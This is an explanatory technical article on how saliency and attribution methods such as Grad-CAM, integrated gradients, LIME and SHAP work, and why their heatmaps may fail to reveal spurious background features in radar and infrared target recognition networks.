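# Reliability of saliency and attribution explanations for target recognition neural networks

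## Target recognition networks, heatmaps and the problem of spurious features

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects or identifies military objects in sensor data, such as a tank in a radar image or a truck in infrared video. Some systems point an operator to part of the image and leave the decision to them, while others, such as missile seekers, work alone. Most current research uses deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples to distinguish vehicle types instead of following rules written by engineers. These networks score very well on the standard tests, but nobody can tell why a network made a particular decision by inspecting its millions of parameters.

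Attribution methods, the usual attempt to supply those grounds, give each pixel or region of an image a score for its part in the network's output. A heatmap, or saliency map, shows these scores as an image, often as a coloured layer over the original. If the colour sits on the tank, most people will conclude that the network recognised the tank. It matters whether that conclusion is justified, because a classifier that has learned to recognise the ground around the vehicles can pass its tests and then fail at the next site.

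### What goes in and what comes out

Radar systems commonly work in three stages (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Perspective on Explainable SAR Target Recognition*). Detection finds places in a large scene that might hold an object, discrimination removes false alarms, and recognition identifies what is left. The recognition network receives only a chip, a small image cut out around one object, often 128 pixels on a side. The chip is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel.

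The network outputs one score for each class in its training data. A final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one across these classes, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. Unless the designer adds a "none of these" option, a network trained on ten vehicles will name one of the ten even for an image chip of empty grass.

Guo and colleagues trained a simple network of five convolutional blocks (layers that pass small filters across the image) to recognize ten vehicle types. It classified 99.90% of the training images and 93.80% of the test images correctly. It also correctly identified a T72, a Soviet tank, in one image chip. A heatmap of that chip made with Grad-CAM, a widely used attribution method, highlighted part of the tank and part of the ground beside it.

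### What a person can check by eye

How useful a heatmap is to a reviewer depends on the sensor. Electro-optical cameras record visible light, so anyone can see whether the highlight is on a turret or a tree.

Mid-wave infrared cameras record heat. *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020) describes the vehicles in its infrared images as greyscale, with uneven heat distribution. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) add further difficulties, including low sensor resolution, a lack of visible structure, and the effects of weather, temperature and time of day. The same vehicle can therefore look quite different from one hour to the next, and different vehicles can look alike. A person can usually still find the vehicle in the frame, but has more trouble deciding whether a warm patch on its flank is a genuine feature of its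 type.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017), in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, point out that its advantage is working at night and in any weather. But SAR images are hard to read. A vehicle appears as scattered bright points and short lines, because the radar receives energy from many separate reflecting parts. Guo and colleagues also describe speckle (grain across the whole image), missing structure, and geometric distortions such as layover, in which the tops of tall objects appear shifted towards the radar. The image also changes strongly with the viewing angle. A reviewer can therefore check whether a heatmap highlights the bright cluster in the middle of the chip, but hardly anyone can tell by eye whether a highlighted point distinguishes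 a T72 from a T62.

### The three regions of a SAR chip

*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides a chip into target, shadow and clutter. The target is the vehicle's own echoes, which are strong and, in the older datasets, at the centre. The shadow is the dark area behind the vehicle, where it blocks the radar beam. Clutter is the surrounding ground, which produces weaker, irregular echoes with a distinct texture. The azimuth, which is the direction from which the radar illuminates the vehicle, and the depression angle, which is how steeply the beam points down, determine the view. A shallow depression angle gives a long shadow.

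A vehicle's shadow makes it hard to set a simple rule for where a heatmap should fall. The shadow lies outside the vehicle, but the vehicle's shape produces it, so a network that uses the shadow is using real information about the target. Clutter such as grass, by contrast, is unrelated to the vehicle parked on it.

The borders between the regions are also somewhat uncertain. Li and colleagues took theirs from SARbake, a public set of masks computed from three-dimensional vehicle models and the viewing geometry, and report that some masks do not fit the actual image. A highlight along the edge of a vehicle may therefore count as target or as clutter depending on the mask.

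### The datasets

Much of the radar evidence comes from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a dataset that two US defence research bodies released in the 1990s. Its ten classes are mostly tanks and armoured carriers, but include a bulldozer and a truck. In the standard test, a network trains on image chips taken at 17 degrees depression and is tested on chips taken at 15 degrees. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, counts 3,671 training and 3,203 test chips and puts the accuracy of current networks at about 99%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the two sets differ by only two degrees and show the same kinds of vehicle on similar flat grassland. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that most of the public images come from one location, and estimate that more than half of all studies on SAR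 target recognition still rely on MSTAR.

SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment) pairs each measured chip in a portion of MSTAR with a simulated one. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes computer models of the vehicles with doors, hatches and equipment set to match photographs from the original collection, because at a radar wavelength of about three centimetres even a small hatch changes the echo. The ground was not matched in this way. In the simulation it is flat, evenly rough and empty, and the paper acknowledges obvious discrepancies in the background. It also reports that accuracy fell dramatically when a network trained only on simulated chips was tested on measured ones. In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) later trained six networks on the simulated half and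 reached between 87% and 94% accuracy on the measured half. The mismatch is useful for studying backgrounds because a network that relied on the simulated ground would be tested on different ground.

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR as a harder successor to MSTAR. A drone-borne radar imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle at four depression angles in five scenes: city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil. Only 11 of the types appear in the woodland and bare-soil scenes. The vehicles sit off-centre in their chips, and each is marked with a rectangular bounding box. The published total is 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that this counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, and works with 97,375 chips. One official test splits the chips at random. Another uses the two simple scenes for training and the three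 cluttered ones for testing, which changes the background but keeps the same vehicle types. The dataset's obvious limitation is that it contains no military vehicles.

The main public source of infrared and visible-light imagery is a video collection that the US Army's night vision laboratory recorded in 2006. Researchers generally call it DSIAC, after the US defence information centre that distributes it. The camera filmed vehicles driving in circles in a desert, by day and by night, from one to five kilometres away. Counts of the vehicles vary. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (Sami, Nasrabadi and Rao, 2023) lists ten, including a D20 field gun that always appears in the frame with an MT-LB carrier. In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024), Mital, Malzard and colleagues dropped that pair because one often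 hides the other, and kept eight classes: a pickup, a sport utility vehicle and six military vehicles.

The collection holds 189 infrared and 97 visible sequences of 1,800 frames each, more than half a million frames in all. It is effectively a small dataset, though, because successive frames are almost identical and the backgrounds are stationary and similar, as Mital and colleagues warn. If a researcher draws training and test frames at random from the same videos, the test set will contain near-copies of the training images, and the score will be too high. Some studies divide the frames more strictly. *YOLOatr* includes a protocol with short ranges for training and longer ones for testing, and Mital and colleagues train on some vehicle orientations and test on others.

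### Spurious features and the tank story

A spurious feature predicts the label in the collected data but has no real connection with the target's identity. Li and colleagues trace such features to non-random collection conditions. If a crew parks one tank type at the dry end of a field and another at the wet end, each type will appear with different clutter, because the height, density and water content of vegetation all affect its radar echo. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce errors on the labelled chips, without favouring features of the tank over those of the vegetation.

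A spurious feature that runs through a whole image collection also appears in the test images, so a network that relies on it can still score well. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a network memorises its training images and does badly on the test images. MSTAR appears to contain spurious features, because networks can identify its vehicles far more often than chance even when researchers blank the vehicles out.

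The best-known illustration of a spurious feature is a story about tanks. In the version that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published in 1992, the US Army trained an early neural network to spot tanks among trees. It succeeded, even on photographs held back from training, but failed completely on a new set. Someone then noticed that the pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of detecting tanks.

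The tank experiment probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern Branwen collected several decades of retellings and found that they contradict each other on almost every detail. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the spurious feature is sunshine, the time of day, the trees, or a difference in how a laboratory developed two rolls of film. No version can be traced to a report of the experiment.

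Branwen did find that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles in about 1963 on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody is known to have shown that Fredkin was right. Branwen guesses that the talk concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their processing also seems to have kept edges and discarded overall brightness, which would have left little brightness information to learn from. The link between the talk and the paper is conjecture, but the tank story still looks like an urban legend.

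Branwen also argues that a modern network is unlikely to fail in this way, because developers routinely vary the brightness of training images and often start from networks already trained on very large and varied photograph collections. These points are reasonable for sunshine but weaker for a dataset like MSTAR, which has ten classes and little variety of ground, because changing the brightness of a chip leaves the texture of the grass intact. Branwen's other argument is that developers would notice the problem, because they would draw a heatmap, see it highlight the trees instead of the tank, and become suspicious.

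### Faithful and plausible

That last argument assumes that the heatmap correctly shows what the network's output depends on. An explanation that does this is faithful. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

If a classifier identifies the T72 by the grass around it, a faithful heatmap would highlight the grass, though it would look like a mistake. A heatmap that highlighted the hull would be plausible but unfaithful, and a reviewer would probably approve the classifier because of it.

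Researchers often score a heatmap by how much of it falls on the object, and some treat the score as a measure of the method's quality. Bauer and colleagues object that a map can be valid even when it contradicts an expert's expectations, because the network may really have used the surroundings. They also repeat a warning from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that an image the network gets wrong can produce much the same map as one it gets right, so a sensible-looking map for a correct answer is weak evidence that the answer was based on sensible features.

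Guo and colleagues, for example, took the highlighted ground in their T72 heatmap to mean that the background had an important influence on the decision, and added that someone would have to judge from the physics of SAR whether this was reasonable. The network may have used the grass or the shadow, or the method may have highlighted more of the image than the network actually depended on. The heatmap alone does not show which. A heatmap confined to the tank would have left a similar doubt. A reviewer deciding whether to accept a classifier may have little more than the trained network and a set of its heatmaps. Can the reviewer tell from these whether the network relies on something other than the vehicle?

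## How attribution methods produce a heatmap

The numbers in a heatmap measure different things depending on the attribution method. Every method divides one number, such as the score for the T72 class, among all the pixels of a chip (16,384 for a 128 by 128 chip). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that this problem has far more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many sets of pixel scores would add up to the same output. Each method needs an extra rule to choose one set.

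*EMWaveNet* (2024), a paper on a radar classifier, lists Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP as methods used on SAR networks. Bauer and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories, ran nine methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and two versions of SHAP. In the formulas below, $x$ is the chip, $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, and $f(x)$ is the network's score for one class. Most methods use the score before it is converted into a probability, since the probability of "T72" can rise just because the scores of other vehicles fall.

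### Plain gradient and input times gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b$$

In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear model approximates it well. The weights of that approximation are the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as each pixel gets brighter. The saliency map shows the size of this rate and ignores its direction:

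$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 moves the score by 0.02 in either direction, the pixel's value on the map is 2. The map shows where a small change to the chip would affect the score most. Producing it takes very little computation, just one backward pass, which runs from the output back through the layers to the pixels. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that the maps tend to be noisy.

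Input times gradient multiplies the same rate by the pixel's brightness and keeps the sign:

$$a_i = x_i \times \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, this product is exactly the amount that the pixel adds to the score, but in a deep network it is only an estimate of that amount. The extra multiplication takes almost no computation, but it means a completely black pixel always gets a value of zero.

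Both methods can miss a feature the network depends on heavily. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input. The score rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, then stays at 1 for any larger input. At an input of 2, the whole score is due to that input, but the gradient is zero because a small change in the input doesn't change the score. In the same way, a tank's turret may be missing from the map if its echo is brighter than it needs to be to settle the classification.

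### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and Taly's remedy, worked out with Yan, was to collect gradients along a whole path instead of at one point. The path starts from a baseline, an image that stands for "nothing here", and ends at the actual chip. With a black baseline, it runs through copies of the chip that get steadily brighter. The pixel's score is

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

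Here $x'$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ sets how far along the path the blended image lies. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the bracket in front of it is the pixel's difference from the baseline. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the difference from the baseline is 2, so the input gets a score of 1, which is correct.

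The pixel scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the map shows how much of the score difference between the chip and the baseline each pixel accounts for. In practice, software averages over a limited number of steps, which makes the total approximate. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, so one map requires 20 to 300 backward passes. Anyone with access to the network can check the total by adding up the map and comparing the result with $f(x) - f(x')$.

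Integrated gradients do not always improve on input times gradient, which is simpler. Wang and colleagues report that the two methods give the same map when the baseline is black and halving every pixel exactly halves the network's score.

### Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation

Other methods change the backward pass. Most image networks contain many ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In an ordinary backward pass, a signal gets back through a ReLU only if the number that went forward through it was positive. An older method, deconvolution, ignores the forward number and lets a signal through only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, applies both conditions. The following made-up numbers show the effect on three units in the same layer.

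| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number going forward | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal coming back | −4 | 5 | 6 |
| Plain gradient passes on | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Deconvolution passes on | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The method again takes one backward pass, and the maps look much cleaner. After so many deletions, however, the values are no longer rates of change, and one can say only that they show fine detail that excites the network through positive signals. The maps leave out evidence against a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) also found in *Grad-CAM* that guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog" on a photograph of both animals. Such a map would be little help in learning what separates a T72 from a T62. Tests that scramble a network's weights have since raised more serious doubts about the method.

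Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the class score as a fixed amount to hand back through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

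In this formula, $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer, and the fraction is unit $i$'s share of unit $k$'s total input. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get relevances of 4 and 2. If it received 3 and −1 instead, the total input is 2, so they get 9 and −3. The relevance in each layer adds up to the same amount, and the finished map shows how the score divides among the pixels.

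Computing one map takes about as much work as a backward pass, although the software needs a suitable rule for every type of layer. When positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, the fraction becomes enormous, so practical versions add a small constant to the denominator. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that different rules can keep the total constant and still produce different maps. According to Wang and colleagues, the common version with the small constant gives much the same result as input times gradient, apart from an overall scaling. Like input times gradient, it cannot assign anything to a black pixel, because $a_i$ in the bottom layer is the pixel's brightness.

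### Why Grad-CAM is coarse

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Each convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of feature maps, which are small grids of numbers showing where in the image a certain pattern occurs. The method usually takes the last such layer, where the patterns have most to do with whole objects and their parts. It first works out a weight for each feature map $A^k$ by averaging the gradient over all $Z$ positions in the grid:

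$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds the feature maps together using these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

The resulting heatmap shows where patterns that raise the class score occur in the image. Producing it requires one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues say this takes at least an order of magnitude less computation than covering up parts of the image in turn.

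The method's weakness is its coarse grid. In VGG, a widely used image network, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions for a photograph 224 pixels wide. A 128-pixel radar chip would give 8 by 8, so the whole heatmap would consist of 64 numbers, each covering a square of 16 by 16 pixels.

A vehicle in the exact centre of the chip, with echoes filling a rectangle 36 pixels long and 18 wide, would touch eight of the squares, in two rows of four, and fill none of them. It would cover 56% of each of the four middle squares and only 7% of each of the four end squares, and the rest would be ground or shadow. All the pixels in a square share one number, so the grid cannot separate the hull from the grass beside it.

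To draw the heatmap, software stretches the grid over the whole chip and fills in the values between the centres of the squares. This makes the map look smooth but adds no information. If one square scores 0.8 and the next scores 0.2, the value falls by less than 0.04 per pixel, so a pixel on the edge of the vehicle and its neighbour on the ground will have nearly the same colour. Some of the highlighted ground in Guo's T72 heatmap may have come from this stretching alone.

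A square is also only a rough guide to which pixels were involved. Each value in the last convolutional layer depends on a much larger part of the chip than its square covers, because every earlier layer combines neighbouring positions.

Using an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the resulting map was much worse at distinguishing classes. They also added detail by multiplying the stretched map by the map from guided backpropagation. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, has sharp edges, but these come entirely from guided backpropagation and are only as reliable as that method.

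### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion needs no gradients. The software covers one patch $P$ with baseline values, runs the network again and records how far the score falls:

$$a_P = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } P \text{ replaced by the baseline})$$

Occlusion covers one patch of the image, measures how the network's output changes, then moves the patch and repeats. The result is easy to understand because each value is the measured effect of losing that piece of the image. The method needs one run of the network for every patch position, so a 64-pixel window moving in steps of 8 across a 224-pixel photograph takes 441 runs. Feature ablation is a close relative that uses patches that do not overlap. Bauer and colleagues applied it to 128-pixel chips divided into blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, which takes about 1,850 runs per chip.

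Hiding one patch at a time can miss features that can substitute for each other. If a network can identify the T72 from either its hull or the grass around it, covering one leaves the other, so the score hardly falls and neither appears on the map.

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) reduces this problem by hiding many patches at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw a random grid of 7 by 7 squares, each with an even chance of being visible or hidden, then stretch it to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. They do this thousands of times and run the network on every masked copy. The score of pixel $i$ is

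$$S_i = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n)\, M_n(i)$$

where $N$ is the number of masks, $p$ is the chance that a pixel is visible, $M_n(i)$ is 1 if mask $n$ shows the pixel and 0 if it hides it, and $\odot$ means multiplying image and mask pixel by pixel. This amounts to the network's average score over the copies in which the pixel is visible. A pixel that has no effect on the network does not get zero. It gets roughly the average score over all the masked copies, so only the differences across a map mean anything.

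Since RISE uses only the network's inputs and outputs, a reviewer could apply it to a classifier whose internals are inaccessible. However, it requires a lot of computation. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and still got noisy maps for some images. The settings have changed little since then, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks with an 8 by 8 grid. On a 128-pixel chip, each grid square would be 16 pixels wide, as in the Grad-CAM example, although the random shifts blur the boundaries between squares.

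### LIME and SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They grey out random selections of these patches, run the network on each altered copy and look for the weights $w$ that make the following sum as small as possible:

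$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w\cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

Each $z$ is one altered copy, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which patches are still visible. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. A patch's weight shows how much its presence raises the score in the simple model. To keep the explanation readable, the method allows only a few patches to have nonzero weights, ten in one example. An explanation for a large image network took about ten minutes in 2016.

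LIME lets the user measure how closely the simple model matches the network on the altered copies, which is a useful safeguard. However, it is limited by its dependence on patches. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of patches would explain that label, because the tone runs through the entire picture. A radar classifier that recognised a class by the overall brightness of the grass in its images would be similarly hard to explain.

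SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are pixels or patches, and the payoff is the class score. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

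$N$ is the set of all players, and $S$ is any group that leaves out player $i$. The payoff $v(S)$ is the network's score when only the members of $S$ are present. The square bracket is the change in score when $i$ joins that group. In the fraction, $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$, and the exclamation mark is the factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the probability that the members of $S$, and nobody else, arrive before $i$ if all the players arrive in random order. The Shapley value of $i$ is therefore the average change in score when $i$ arrives, taken over all possible orders.

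Sundararajan and colleagues compare the Shapley value with integrated gradients on a network whose score is the smaller of its two inputs. The inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. The Shapley value switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each input's effect on the score over both orders. The first input switched adds nothing, because the other is still zero, and the second raises the score from 0 to 1. Each input comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets ½. Integrated gradients give the whole score to the input with the value 1, because it is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

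The exact calculation is hopeless for single pixels, since the number of groups doubles with every player, and a chip has 16,384 of them. Li and colleagues avoided the difficulty by treating target, shadow and clutter as three players, which leaves only eight groups. SHAP software uses approximations. Kernel SHAP divides the image into patches and fits a linear model as LIME does, but it takes the influence of each altered copy from the Shapley formula. With $m$ out of $M$ patches visible, that influence is

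$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{m}\,m\,(M-m)}$$

where $\binom{M}{m}$ is the number of ways to choose $m$ patches from $M$. Copies with nearly everything visible or nearly everything hidden count most. With ten patches, a copy showing one of them has 70 times the influence of a copy showing five. In the Sandia work the patches were squares that took in parts of the vehicle together with the ground next to it, so Kernel SHAP had the same problem at the vehicle's edge as Grad-CAM.

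Another difficulty is choosing what to feed the network in place of an absent player. In theory, Lundberg and Lee replace it with values that are likely given the rest of the image, but most software assumes that pixels are independent and uses a baseline or values from other images. In a radar chip this can produce impossible scenes, such as a tank with bright grass where its shadow must fall. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) proposes a version of Shapley values for radar networks that does not assume independence.

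### The black baseline and the radar shadow

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black baseline for photographs because a black image shows no objects. In a radar chip, however, a black region can be a vehicle's shadow, which carries information about the target.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a vehicle pixel has a value of 0.90, a grass pixel 0.30 and a shadow pixel 0.02. Suppose also that the network depends equally on all three, so each has an average gradient of magnitude 2. The shadow's gradient is negative because the network relies on the shadow being dark, so brightening it would lower the score. Integrated gradients multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. The last column uses a grey baseline for comparison and assumes, for simplicity, that the average gradients stay the same.

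| Pixel | Brightness | Average gradient | Score with black baseline (0) | Score with grey baseline (0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.90 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| Grass | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Shadow | 0.02 | −2 | −0.04 | 0.56 |

With the black baseline, the shadow pixel barely appears in the map. Its gradient would have to be 45 times as large to match the vehicle pixel's score.

Occlusion has the same defect. Painting the shadow black changes each pixel only from 0.02 to 0, so the network receives almost the same chip and gives almost the same score. RISE dims hidden pixels to zero, so a shadow pixel is nearly the same whether or not a mask hides it, and it gets about the score of a pixel that has no effect. By contrast, blacking out a patch of grass changes the chip a great deal and may create something that resembles a shadow. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed a similar effect in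 photographs, where an oval piece of image on a plain background could lead a classifier to answer "balloon".

The problem also makes spurious features harder to find. Roads, calm water and other smooth surfaces reflect the beam away from the radar and appear dark. If one vehicle type always stood on such a surface, a network could learn to recognise it by the dark ground. A map with a black baseline would hardly show this, and the reviewer would see only the highlight on the vehicle.

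Bauer and colleagues, who used black baselines themselves, warn against drawing conclusions about shadows from such maps, because the maps would assign shadows no influence over the classification. They suggest deconvolution, plain gradient saliency and input times gradient as better suited to the purpose. Of the three, only the plain gradient looks safe for shadows. It would give the shadow pixel in the table 2, the same as the other two pixels, although it can still miss a feature once the score has levelled off. Input times gradient multiplies by brightness, which gives the shadow pixel −0.04 again. Deconvolution does not multiply by brightness, but it removes negative signals on the way back through the network, and the shadow's effect in this example is negative.

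### Other baselines

A baseline of zero may not be black, because many programs prepare an image for the network by subtracting the average brightness and rescaling the result. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that masking an image after this step fills the hidden parts with the shade that has become zero. Ground covers most of a radar chip, so the average brightness is likely to be close to that of the grass. The "zero" baseline is then the grey one in the table, which restores the shadow's attribution but gives the grass pixel none. For a reviewer checking whether a network has learned to recognise the background, missing the grass is a worse error than missing the shadow, and it cannot be seen from the heatmap alone.

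*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) observes that any constant baseline, including grey, makes pixels of the same value unimportant. The zero baseline is still common despite this, and *Feature salience* (2026) uses it for SHAP.

Random noise is one alternative, which Sundararajan and colleagues mentioned in their original proposal. Li and colleagues adopted it for radar. Belloni had earlier replaced missing regions with zeros, but Li and colleagues used random positive values so that the filling would differ from target, clutter and shadow. Neither filling gave a score of zero in every class when nothing was present, so Li and colleagues reported each region's relative share instead of its raw value.

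A blurred copy of the chip keeps the baseline close to the original scene. But as the blur increases, every pixel approaches the average brightness, and the grass again becomes hard to see in the heatmap. Another option is to average the maps from a black and a white baseline. With the gradients in the table, the shadow pixel would get 0.96, the vehicle pixel 0.80 and the grass pixel −0.40. The grass would then be visible but would appear to count against the class.

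Expected gradients, the method in the 2019 paper on attribution priors, uses real images from the dataset as baselines and averages the results, so no single shade automatically gets zero attribution. In a linear model, though, the average is the pixel's weight times its difference from its mean value across the dataset, a result that Lundberg and Lee derive for SHAP. Grass of ordinary brightness would therefore get almost no attribution. If the T72s stood on slightly brighter grass, at 0.35 against a mean of 0.30, each grass pixel with a weight of 2 would get 0.10. That value is small but appropriate, because the network could use the difference in brightness to identify the class. Shadows may still get too little attribution if they fall in the same part of most chips, because most of the baselines will be dark there too.

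Some researchers generate a realistic image as the baseline. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes a method that trains an image generator alongside the classifier and edits the original image until the class score is close to zero. For a tank chip, the ideal baseline would be the same field without the tank or its shadow. The map would then show the effect of adding the tank and its shadow, but not whether the network also used the field, because the field would be the same in both images.

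## What the mathematics does and does not guarantee

Nobody has a correct heatmap against which to check an attribution method. If covering the highest-scoring pixels makes a network's score collapse, the map may be right, or the score may have dropped because the covered image is unlike the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no test they could think of could separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the network or the altered images, so they instead listed properties, or axioms, that any acceptable method should have. Integrated gradients and SHAP owe much of their reputation to satisfying these axioms.

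### The axioms

- Completeness: the pixel scores add up to the difference between the network's score for the chip and its score for the baseline.
- Sensitivity: if the chip and the baseline differ in only one pixel and get different scores, that pixel must have a nonzero attribution. A pixel that never affects the score must have an attribution of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible image must get the same maps, however differently their layers work.
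- Linearity: if a network's score is a weighted sum of the scores of two smaller networks, its map must be the same weighted sum of their maps.

The plain gradient fails the first half of sensitivity, and layer-wise relevance propagation fails implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a proof that any method with all these properties must add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the chip. Integrated gradients use the straight path, the only single path that always gives interchangeable pixels equal credit. Shapley values average over many paths that each change one pixel at a time.

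Wang and colleagues caution that the axioms may be desirable but not enough to make an explanation useful.

### Four networks and two features

Suppose a network's score for the T72 class is $2v + g(b)$, where $v$ is the brightness of the vehicle and $b$ is the brightness of the grass. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that, for a function of a single feature, the only attribution satisfying completeness and sensitivity is the function's value at the chip minus its value at the baseline. Linearity extends this result to the sum of the two terms. If the vehicle's brightness is 0.90, the grass's brightness is 0.30 and the baseline is black, every method that satisfies these axioms must attribute 1.80 to the vehicle and $g(0.30) - g(0)$ to the grass. The table compares four possible networks that differ only in the grass term.

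| Network | Grass term $g(b)$ | Grass attribution | Score change if grass brightens to 0.40 | Score change if grass darkens to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | $5b$ up to 0.15, then $5(0.30 - b)$ | 0 | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| C | $2b$ | 0.60 | +0.20 | −0.50 |
| D | $6b$ up to 0.10, then 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.30 |

Networks A and B have the same attribution map, with all the attribution on the vehicle. Network A ignores the grass, but network B's score drops by half a point when the grass gets slightly brighter. Integrated gradients gives B's grass zero attribution because the gradient is 5 along the first half of the path and −5 along the second, so the two halves cancel. This is consistent with the axioms, since sensitivity guarantees zero attribution for features the network ignores but still allows it for features the network uses.

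The plain gradient at the chip distinguishes A from B, since it is 0 for one and −5 for the other. However, one number per feature cannot describe a whole curve, and the gradient is also 0 for network D, which would lose 0.30 on darker ground.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this weakness into a general result. They treat reading a map as a statistical test. In radar terms, a reviewer might want to know whether a network's score responds to the grass when its brightness varies between 0.25 and 0.35. The reviewer looks at the attribution and applies some rule, which may include tossing a coin. If $h$ is the probability that the rule flags a network as using the grass, the theorem is

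$$\min_{\text{networks that respond}} h \;\le\; \max_{\text{networks that do not}} h$$

A rule that flags every grass-using network at least 90% of the time must therefore also flag some grass-ignoring network at least 90% of the time. Flagging 90% of networks at random, without looking at the map, would do equally well. The result holds for every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

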